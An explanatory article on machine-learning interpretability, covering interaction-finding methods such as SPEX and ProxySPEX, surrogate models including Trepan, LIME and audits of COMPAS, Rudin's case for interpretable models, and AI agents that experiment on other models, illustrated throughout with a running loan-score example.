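It is also tempting to estimate effects from a set of covering tests, which can go badly wrong. Four loan applications cover every pair of values:

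| Steady income (A) | Low debt (B) | Guarantor (C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The two applicants with low debt average 20 and the two without it average 30. Read additively, these averages imply that low debt lowers an applicant's score by 10 points, when it actually raises it by 10. In these four tests, the applicants with low debt are exactly those with either income or a guarantor but not both. The difference between the averages therefore mixes the effect of low debt with the effect of combining income and a guarantor, which statisticians call aliasing.

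The estimate from the other four rows of the full table has the opposite error, giving +30 for the effect of low debt. Averaging −10 and +30 gives the correct +10. So covering every pair gives a tester a chance to trigger any fault that a pair causes, but estimating an effect requires tests that can separate it from other effects.

### SPEX

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), deliberately uses aliasing to find interactions among as many as about 1,000 features of a language model's input, such as words, sentences or image patches. It replaces some features with a mask symbol, or blurs them in images, then runs the model and records one number. For a classifier, this is the score of a category. For generated text, it measures how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress",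 methods that score words individually give "never" and "fails" positive scores but don't show that the two words are positive only as a pair.

The mathematics rests on the fact that any function of n yes-or-no features is a sum of at most 2ⁿ terms, one for each set of features. Let a, b and c be +1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent. The loan score is then

f = 25 + 20a + 5b + 10c + 10ac.

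This is its Fourier expansion. Apart from the constant, it has four non-zero terms out of a possible seven. The squares of their coefficients are 400, 25, 100 and 100, which are the variance components used to compute the Sobol indices. Because the loan score has no three-way term, doubling the coefficients of a, b and c also gives their Shapley values, which are 40, 10 and 20.

The guarantor, C, has a separate term in the Fourier expansion but not in the lender's formula. The formula measures effects from an empty application, while the expansion averages them over all combinations of inputs. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier version because it handles noise better. The 40 in the lender's formula comes from adding and subtracting four outputs, so small errors in each can add up, and an interaction of order 5 involves 32 outputs. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so if each output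 is off by at most e, the coefficient is also off by at most e.

SPEX assumes that the expansion is sparse (only a few terms are large) and that the large terms have low order. It then searches for those terms.

SPEX runs the model on sets of masks that each merge many coefficients into a small number of sums. In the four covering tests above, for example, the terms 5b and 10ac merge into 5 − 10 = −5. If large coefficients are rare, most sums contain at most one of them. To identify that coefficient's term, SPEX repeats the runs with chosen features flipped from hidden to visible or the reverse. Flipping a feature reverses the sign of every term that contains it. If a sum has only one large term, each flip either leaves the sum unchanged or reverses its sign, and the pattern of reversals identifies the features in the term. If two large terms have merged, the size of the sum changes as well.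 Flipping A in the four tests, for example, produces the other four rows of the loan table and changes the sum from −5 to +15.

Flipping 1,000 features one by one would take 1,000 repeats. SPEX instead flips them in groups, using a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code from digital communications. About 55 repeats are enough, even if noise gives a few sums the wrong sign. Whenever SPEX identifies a term, it subtracts that term from the other sums, which may leave another large term alone in one of them. The experiments allow for interactions of up to about five features.

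In their main setting, Kang and colleagues ran the model 31,488 times to explain an input with 93 to 215 features and 43,008 times to explain one with 974 to 1,992. Another setting uses a sixteenth as many runs.

They measured faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the model's output under 10,000 new random masks:

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the output).

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For the loan score, the best explanation without interactions misses only the 10ac term and scores 1 − 100/625 = 0.84. The Shapley values, read as the formula 40A + 10B + 20C, score 0.68.

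The tests used 160 film reviews and 200 questions, 100 each from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. DistilBERT, a small model, classified the reviews, and a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters answered the questions.

| Input | SPEX | Best method without interactions | SHAP |
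|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP's very low scores are a little unfair, since Shapley values only have to add up correctly for the complete input. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and SPEX's advantage there is large for short inputs and sometimes slight for long ones. Methods that list every interaction do about as well as SPEX on short inputs. For HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences, one that lists only pairs scored 0.59 against 0.57 for SPEX. Unlike these methods, SPEX can handle inputs for which such a list would be far too long.

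R² also mainly measures how well the explanation predicts the model's output on heavily masked text. Random masks hide about half the input, and for a 256-word review nearly every mask hides between 104 and 152 words. A high score is therefore weaker evidence about small edits to the original, which are usually what a person asking "why?" has in mind.

Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering each HotpotQA question. SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than two methods that list interactions up to order 3. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. Agreement with human labels is evidence that an explanation is plausible to people, but not that it is faithful to the model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026)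 adds that the labels are a flat list of sentences, so matching them doesn't test whether people can understand interactions. It also criticizes SPEX for being tested on only a few datasets.

Kang and colleagues came closer to a direct test with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, then asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative attributions to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

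In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) then edited the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that the four words mattered, but the evidence for a four-way interaction would be stronger if they had also reported the effect of replacing only "pulling" and "lever".

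### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation is a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by also assuming hierarchy, which means that when a combination of features matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. The loan score fits this pattern because it has terms in a and c as well as ac.

To test whether language models fit the hierarchy assumption, researchers took the terms with the largest effects for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They removed one feature at a time from each term and found that the remaining term was also on the list in more than 80% of cases. This somewhat overstates the support for the assumption, because single-feature terms pass automatically if the constant is on the list. A stricter measure counts a term only if every smaller combination within it is also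 on the list. This measure fell as the list grew longer but still favoured hierarchy. Both measures use terms that SPEX had found, so they can't detect interactions that SPEX would miss.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data on whichever feature most reduces the error, and boosting adds many trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. Together, the trees form a surrogate for the model's behaviour on one input.

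Trees suit hierarchical interactions because each split after the first divides a group made by an earlier split. On the loan data, the first split is on income, and the average is 45 for people with steady income and 5 for the rest. A split on the guarantor divides the steady-income group into two groups with averages of 65 and 25, while the guarantor makes no difference for the rest. The tree captures this interaction without a search through pairs of inputs.

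ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier terms from the trees, starting from the bottom. At each split, half the sum of the two branches gives the terms without the splitting feature, and half the difference gives the terms with it. In the example, the branch without income is 5 and the branch with income is 45 + 20c. Half their sum is 25 + 10c, and half their difference is 20 + 10c, which is multiplied by a to give 20a + 10ac. These coefficients are correct for everything except debt, which further splits would add. In the experiments, keeping about 200 terms lost almost no accuracy.

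Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews, 50 HotpotQA questions, 50 DROP questions and 50 captioned images, with 60 to 512 features each, and compared it with a lasso fitted to single features. They used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, or 4,096 to 16,384 for an input of 256 words. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average, and it kept improving with more runs after the lasso had levelled off. They also used each explanation to choose which features to remove for the biggest change in output, and removing the features that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more.

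Fitting the trees takes time, so the tenfold reduction in runs cut the total time threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images. These results come from only 170 inputs. The main text and the appendix also name different versions of Llama, so it is unclear which language model produced some of the results.

The same procedure works when the "features" are parts of the model. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of 96 attention heads, components that move information between words, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They fitted ProxySPEX to the model's accuracy on 120 history questions and used the result to decide which heads to keep. The reduced models did better on the other 111 questions than models reduced using a lasso.

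Measuring interactions is not always worth the computation, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched the same kind of model for heads important to arithmetic, using a method that ignores interactions. With 300 runs over all 1,024 heads, this method performed about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 heads. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget in this comparison, so the result shows that a simpler method can be enough for this task, but is weaker evidence about which is better in general.

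### When the assumptions fail

Hierarchy fails when features matter only in combination. If a model's output depends on whether exactly one of two words is present, neither word has any effect on average, and splitting on either one alone doesn't improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues simulated a function made of ten random five-way interactions with no lower-order terms, and boosted trees did poorly on it. SPEX doesn't need hierarchy, so it should do better on such a function.

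Sparsity fails even for an ordinary all-or-nothing rule. Suppose the loan form gains ten new boxes, and the model adds 100 points only if an applicant ticks all ten. This bonus is one extra term in the lender's formula but becomes 1,024 tiny terms of equal size in the Fourier expansion. A random mask leaves all ten boxes ticked only once in 1,024 times, so the bonus contributes about 10 to a variance of about 635. An explanation that misses the bonus can still have an R² of 0.98 and be wrong by 100 points about an applicant who ticked all ten boxes. A secret phrase that changes a language model's behaviour could work in the same way.

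*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) sets out conditions under which a few interactions reproduce a network's output on every mask. These include that the network doesn't use interactions above some order, and that its output, on average, doesn't fall too sharply as more of the input is hidden. The ten-box bonus violates the second condition because it disappears if any box is empty. The paper reports that a small set of strong interactions dominates language models' predictions in practice. That may be true of typical prompts but not of the unusual prompt that somebody needs to explain.

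### Successors in 2026

ProxySPEX calculates the interactions in its trees, which only approximate those in the model. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, tries to correct the difference. It also fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, but it calculates Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly from the trees, with a formula that stays fast for deep trees. It then estimates the interactions in the trees' errors and adds them to the result, which would be exact if the method used every possible mask.

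The correction can do more harm than good. For Shapley interactions of order k among n features, the bound on its variance grows with nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. With 1,000 features, keeping this bound small takes far more than 1,000 runs for pairs and far more than a million for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. They also tried it when explaining how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had scored 200 image–caption pairs. It made the calculation about ten times slower without improving it.

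Across 54 datasets, they report lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method, often by several orders of magnitude. The benchmark is their own, and in many of the tabular datasets the model being explained was a set of boosted trees, which favours a method based on trees. They acknowledge this and found that the advantage held for other kinds of model. Calculating an error requires knowing the true interactions, which they could compute only by brute force for inputs with up to 25 features, or with special shortcuts for trees and graph networks. The true interactions are not available for a long prompt to a language model, so researchers still have to measure how well the explanation predicts the output under random masks.

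## Training a simpler model to imitate the first

ProxySPEX fits trees to a model's behaviour on masked copies of one input. A global surrogate is meant to imitate the target model over its whole range of inputs. It may be a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a weighted sum, which people read in place of the original model to get an explanation.

To build a surrogate, a researcher collects inputs, runs the target model on them and fits a simpler model to the outputs rather than to the correct answers. If a lender's model gives high scores to people who go on to default, a good surrogate gives them high scores too. The researcher then measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the target model, on inputs that were not used in the fitting.

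For the loan score, the weighted sum with the smallest squared error over all eight rows is

g = −10 + 40A + 10B + 20C.

It captures 84% of the variance and misses only the interaction between income and the guarantor. A tree with only two splits captures 96%. The tree first splits applicants by whether they have a steady income, then splits those who do by whether they also have a guarantor.

| Income (A) | Debt (B) | Guarantor (C) | Lender's score | Weighted sum | Two-split tree |
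|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | 60 | 65 |

The weighted sum is off by 10 in every row. It gives our applicant 60 instead of 70 and, like the Shapley values, assigns 20 points to a guarantor even when there is no steady income. The tree handles the guarantor correctly but leaves out debt. An applicant who relied on the tree would see no reason to pay off a loan, so for that applicant it is the worse explanation despite its higher fidelity.

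Fidelity also depends on whether one compares scores or decisions. If the lender approves everyone who scores 50 or more, both surrogates match the lender's decision in all eight rows, so their fidelity is 100% for decisions, compared with 84% and 96% for scores.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when features are independent, the best additive summary of a model is the sum of its partial dependence curves, and that it loses exactly the share of variance due to interactions. The weighted sum above is an example. The result does not hold for correlated features. On 13 real datasets, additive summaries built with other methods, including SHAP, beat the sum of partial dependence curves in 48% of cases.

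An additive surrogate can have perfect fidelity on real applicants and still attribute the score to the wrong feature. In the town where exactly the people with steady income have a guarantor, the formula 60C + 10B reproduces every applicant's loan score, even though it has no interaction term and doesn't use income.

### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes Trepan, an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples for deeper splits, because each split divides the examples that remain. Trepan can add examples by generating inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a split and classifying them with the network. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, to choose each split.

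Trepan always expands the branch where fidelity can improve most. It calculates this potential gain by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those for which the tree's output differs from the network's. A split can combine several conditions, as in "at least two of these three", so it can express more than a single condition. Trepan stops growing the tree when nearly all the inputs in each branch belong to one class, or when the tree reaches 15 splits.

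Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the percentage of test cases that the tree and the network classified the same way. They compared Trepan with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the correct answers.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the reading of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
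| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were small, with about 9 to 12 splits on average. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan used 10 splits and C4.5 used 155.

In the promoter result, the tree and the network differ by only three points in accuracy but disagree on one sequence in seven. Because there are two classes, either the tree or the network is right each time they disagree. The figures imply that the tree gives the correct answer on about 60% of the sequences that the network gets wrong. The tree therefore fails to reproduce most of the network's mistakes, which limits its use for explaining them.

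Trepan also generates inputs by drawing each feature's value separately from the training data, so its explanation, like marginal Shapley values, can depend on how the network behaves on combinations of values that never occur.

### Auditing a model from outside

Trepan needs to query the network without limit, which journalists, regulators and the people a model scores often can't do. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) introduces an audit that requires only a dataset of past cases, each with the model's score and the actual outcome.

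An auditor can fit two models to the same cases. The mimic model predicts the original model's risk score, and the outcome model predicts what happened. Each model is a sum of curves, one per feature, with optional terms for pairs of features, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the mimic's age curve is higher than the outcome model's for some age group, the score assigns that group more risk than the outcomes support.

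Tan and colleagues first checked the method on two scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a formula that estimates the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. From 126,457 stops with 40 recorded features, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the rest 0. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The mimic gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

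They then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the data from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. The two models treated the number of prior offences similarly, but the mimic assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the outcome model did. It also assigned low risk to 18- and 19-year-olds, which the outcomes did not support.

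These findings are tentative because the mimic did not reproduce the COMPAS scores closely. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more flexible models did no better. One possible cause is that the score relies on useful information missing from the dataset. Tan and colleagues reason that, if so, the mimic and the outcome model should make their larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was about 0.1 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited. Some of the apparent effect of race may therefore be due to a feature that ProPublica never obtained.

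### LIME

LIME gives up on imitating the whole model and fits a simple one around a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by describing the input in terms a person can follow, such as which words a text contains. LIME then creates thousands of altered copies with some of the words missing, runs the target model on each and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Copies closer to the original count for more. The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

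Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of 1s and 0s that records which features z kept. D is the distance between x and z. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance, and therefore how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of features, often to ten.

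"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The paper also reports tests on models that used at most ten known features for any prediction. LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average.

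The loan score shows how much the kernel width matters. Suppose that LIME's sample contains all eight rows equally often and that removing a feature multiplies a row's weight by a fixed factor.

| Factor for each removed feature | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Guarantor (C) | Constant | Score given to our applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every row counts equally) | 40 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 50 | 10 | 30 | −22.5 | 67.5 |
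| 1/9 | 56 | 10 | 36 | −32.4 | 69.6 |
| Almost 0 | 60 | 10 | 40 | −40 | 70 |

LIME gives the same answer as the global surrogate when the neighbourhood is very wide, and gives the removal effects when it is very narrow. Its estimate of a guarantor's worth can be anything from 20 to 40 points without being wrong, because each estimate describes a neighbourhood of a different size.

There is no general rule for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that it should be small where the model's output bends sharply, but that people who need an explanation usually don't know where that is.

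Sampling is the other source of variation. When a model has hundreds of features, LIME cannot try every altered copy of an input, so each run uses a different random selection. An unlucky selection can reverse the sign of an effect, as the four covering tests did for low debt. Larger samples reduce this noise, but narrow neighbourhoods increase it because only a few copies carry much weight.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on a fixed model that predicts income from census records. Patel ran LIME five times for each of 120 people, with 5,000 altered copies per run, and found it 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP. The comparison favours KernelSHAP because it used more model inputs, about 60,000 per explanation, from testing 1,500 sets of features against 40 reference records.

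Patel also replaced each person's age with the middle of a broad age band. In four of six versions of this test, LIME's raw attribution for age changed no more than it did when Patel ran LIME again. Without the repeat runs, someone could easily have mistaken that noise for an effect of the age bands. The quality of LIME's local fit stayed almost constant, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

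Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but only because each run repeats the same random selection. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's problems and proposed repairs, notes that a user who sees an explanation change can't tell whether LIME or the model caused it. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the usual sampling ignores how features depend on each other, so LIME, too, can base its explanation on applicants who could not exist.

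Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. A weighted sum may fit the model badly even close to the input, though LIME can detect this and report the error. The chosen features may also be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a classifier calls every sepia photograph "retro", a list of important patches won't show that rule.

### Rudin's case against imitations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should not rest on a model that people can understand only through an imitation. If the imitation always matched the model, it could replace it. An imitation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the model 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

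That conclusion is too strong when one can query the original model, because a loan officer can run both models on the applicant's data and see whether they agree. But agreement doesn't answer Rudin's other objection, that a surrogate may compute the same output from different features, as 60C + 10B does.

Rudin's example is COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. She replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model that captures their effects badly can use race to make up the difference. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

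The same doubt applies to the race curve in Tan and colleagues' audit. But they included race deliberately, because a score that doesn't use race as an input can still treat groups differently through other variables. Their curve is better evidence of how scores differ between groups than of how COMPAS computes them.

Rudin proposes instead using models that people can read from the start. She calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate. She says that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on properly prepared data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data.

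To predict reoffending, she offers a list of rules found by an algorithm called CORELS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. If clerks enter 1% of those factors wrongly, most defendants' forms will contain at least one mistake.

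Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, since it requires only the evidence needed to settle the argument in each case.

### Replies to Rudin

*Improving Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether readable models are less accurate. The audits by Tan and colleagues support Rudin's view that they need not be. In predicting outcomes for COMPAS defendants and Lending Club borrowers, linear models, sums of curves and random forests scored within about 0.02 of each other on AUC, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.

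Craven and Shavlik's networks beat directly trained trees on all four tasks, which seems to favour the other side. But on heart disease, Trepan's small tree was almost 11 points more accurate than C4.5's, so an accurate small tree existed and C4.5 had failed to find it. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy from using a simple model therefore came from a failure of search, which is the problem CORELS addresses. A hospital could also have used Trepan's tree instead of the network, losing under three points of accuracy.

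Black boxes are easier to justify for images and language, where individual raw inputs mean little. Rudin makes a weaker claim here, that some forms of interpretability are possible in computer vision without losing accuracy.

Selbæk and Hammer give a different argument for explaining a black box. When features are independent, an additive summary of a complex model omits the same information as an additive model used in its place, but the complex model can still use interactions between features to predict. This is a good argument if only accuracy matters. It won't satisfy someone who wants to contest a decision, because the summary leaves out the interactions that make the model more accurate.

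Sometimes the model cannot be replaced. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that old or inaccessible systems can only be explained after the fact. It also describes a study by Bell and colleagues in two areas of public policy, which found that interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes.

COMPAS shows why outsiders need surrogates. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. It is a black box because it is a trade secret, and a defendant can't choose a different model. Until a law like the one Rudin proposes exists, an imperfect imitation may be the best evidence the defendant can get.

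Rudin also concedes that post-hoc explanations can catch serious faults. She describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" on x-ray images, though the word indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She writes that either an interpretable model or an explanation of the black box would have exposed this.

### Language models built to be interpretable

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) extended the case for interpretability by design to language models. Its authors work for Guide Labs, which built the 8-billion-parameter model the paper describes, Steerling-8B, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

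Steerling learns by filling in masked words. A mask is therefore a familiar input, and masking a word to measure its effect doesn't push the model into conditions it never met in training. Before the last step of the calculation, the network also has to express its state in terms of named concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". The score of each candidate word is then exactly

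score = sum of the concepts' contributions + a remainder.

To train this part, Guide Labs built a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens (words or word fragments) with them. A user can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output without retraining the model.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of other open 8-billion-parameter models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The comparison did not include the strongest commercial models, and it can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance because the models differ in other ways. For better evidence, they trained series of models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the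 reduction did not grow with scale. The larger models also scored better on measures of interpretability that Guide Labs designed.

The claim is also narrower than Rudin's standard. A person can check every rule in a CORELS list, whereas Steerling shows how concepts add up to an output but not how the network arrived at those concepts. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable, and they warn that a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender.

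Steerling's attribution for a word is the drop in the output's score when only that word is masked. This number is more trustworthy because the masks are familiar to the model, but it still measures the effect of removing one word. Two words that matter only as a pair would therefore each get full credit, just as income and the guarantor did.

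## A second AI that experiments on the model

An investigator agent, usually a large language model that can run code, chooses each new input based on the results so far, whereas a surrogate learns from inputs selected by a fixed rule. The agent runs the model under study on a few inputs, observes the outputs and forms a hypothesis. It then looks for an input for which this hypothesis and competing hypotheses predict different outputs, and tests it. If the prediction fails, the agent revises the hypothesis and tests again. When it sees nothing left to revise, or reaches a limit on the number of tests, it writes a description of the model's behavior.

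Suppose an agent can submit applications to our lender and see only the scores. An empty application scores 0. Steady income alone gives 20, low debt alone gives 10 and a guarantor alone gives 0. The simplest hypothesis is that a guarantor never affects the score, but a language model trained on text about lending might also propose that it does so only alongside steady income, or only alongside low debt. The agent then needs tests that distinguish these three hypotheses.

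| Hypothesis | Predicted score: low debt and guarantor | Predicted score: steady income and guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| The guarantor never counts | 10 | 20 |
| The guarantor counts only with steady income | 10 | More than 20 |
| The guarantor counts only with low debt | More than 10 | 20 |

The actual scores are 10 and 60, which fit only the second hypothesis. That hypothesis predicts 70 for an applicant with all three features, and one more run confirms this. If the agent had tried only low debt with a guarantor, it would have seen the 10 it expected and might have stopped there, more confident in a wrong answer.

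The agent used seven of the eight possible applications, so it saved only one test, but it could save many on a longer form. Random masks would almost never trigger the ten-box bonus, while an agent that reads the form might tick every box in its second test. An agent can also state a rule that a list of attributions can't express, such as "a guarantor adds 40 points, but only for applicants with steady income". However, its search depends on which tests it chooses. Its assumptions about the model come from what it learned about lenders in training, whereas SPEX's assumptions are explicit.

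### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

The largest early project of this kind involved almost no experimenting. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. A neuron is a unit that computes one of a network's activations, which are internal numbers. Each description had to identify the texts that make a neuron's activation high, so it explained that activation rather than the model's output.

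The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* summarises the method's three steps. GPT-4 first receives pieces of text with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of the neuron. It then uses the explanation to simulate the neuron, predicting how strongly it would activate. Finally, a score measures how well the simulated activations match the real ones.

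Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than humans', but they improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded. This process is a small version of the investigator loop.

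Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that had scored 0.8 or more. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that fit the explanation and sentences known to activate the neuron. The neurons activated on only 64% of the words that fit their explanations (precision), and 50% of the words on which they activated fit the explanations (recall). One neuron supposedly responded to days of the week, but it did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence and did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia.

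The original score can miss such errors because it uses only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the ten texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is about 0.5%.

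The two results differ partly because Huang and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Even so, someone who reads that a neuron "responds to days of the week" will expect it to respond to Thursday.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether the model uses these neurons as the explanations suggest. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation during the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with its activation for a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence of such effects. The explanations could still be right, because a network can spread a concept over many neurons, and changing just one of them would then do little.

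### FIND

To find out whether an agent's descriptions are correct, one needs functions with known answers. Earlier tests had used only a few dozen. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built over 2,000, in four groups:

- functions of a number, such as a straight line or a wave, some with added noise or with an interval where the output is random
- operations on strings of letters, such as reversing a word and then replacing a letter
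- detectors that give a high output for words related to a concept, such as road transport
- relations, such as country to capital, sometimes with an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in Asia.

An agent could run a function on any inputs it chose. If the function worked on numbers or strings, the agent had to write code that reproduced it. Schwettmann and colleagues then compared that code with the real function on test inputs. They tested descriptions in words by giving them to another language model, which had to pick which of three examples matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

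In one run of the loop, GPT-4 first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" produced a high output (0.98). It then tried "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (almost 0), next "bus" (0.98), "boat" (almost 0) and "train" (0.13), and finally "motorcycle" (0.95), "helicopter" and "submarine" (both almost 0). It concluded that the function detects ground transportation vehicles, but the correct answer was road transport. The low output for "train" had already ruled out the broader description.

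In another run, GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 on a function that falls steeply between about 5 and 8. It then reported that the fall was between −6 and 0, even though it had measured the function at 0 and found no drop. GPT-4 already had the data it needed, so more experiments would not have helped.

These are the success rates for GPT-4, the best of the four models tested:

| Functions and test | Agent choosing its own inputs | Fixed examples only | Fixed examples, then experiments |
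|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, by code | 33% | – | – |
| Strings, by code | 23% | – | – |
| Strings, by description | 82% | – | – |
| Concepts, by description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relations, by description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The results for string functions depend heavily on the test, because a vague description is often enough to pick the right example out of three, but code has to produce every letter correctly.

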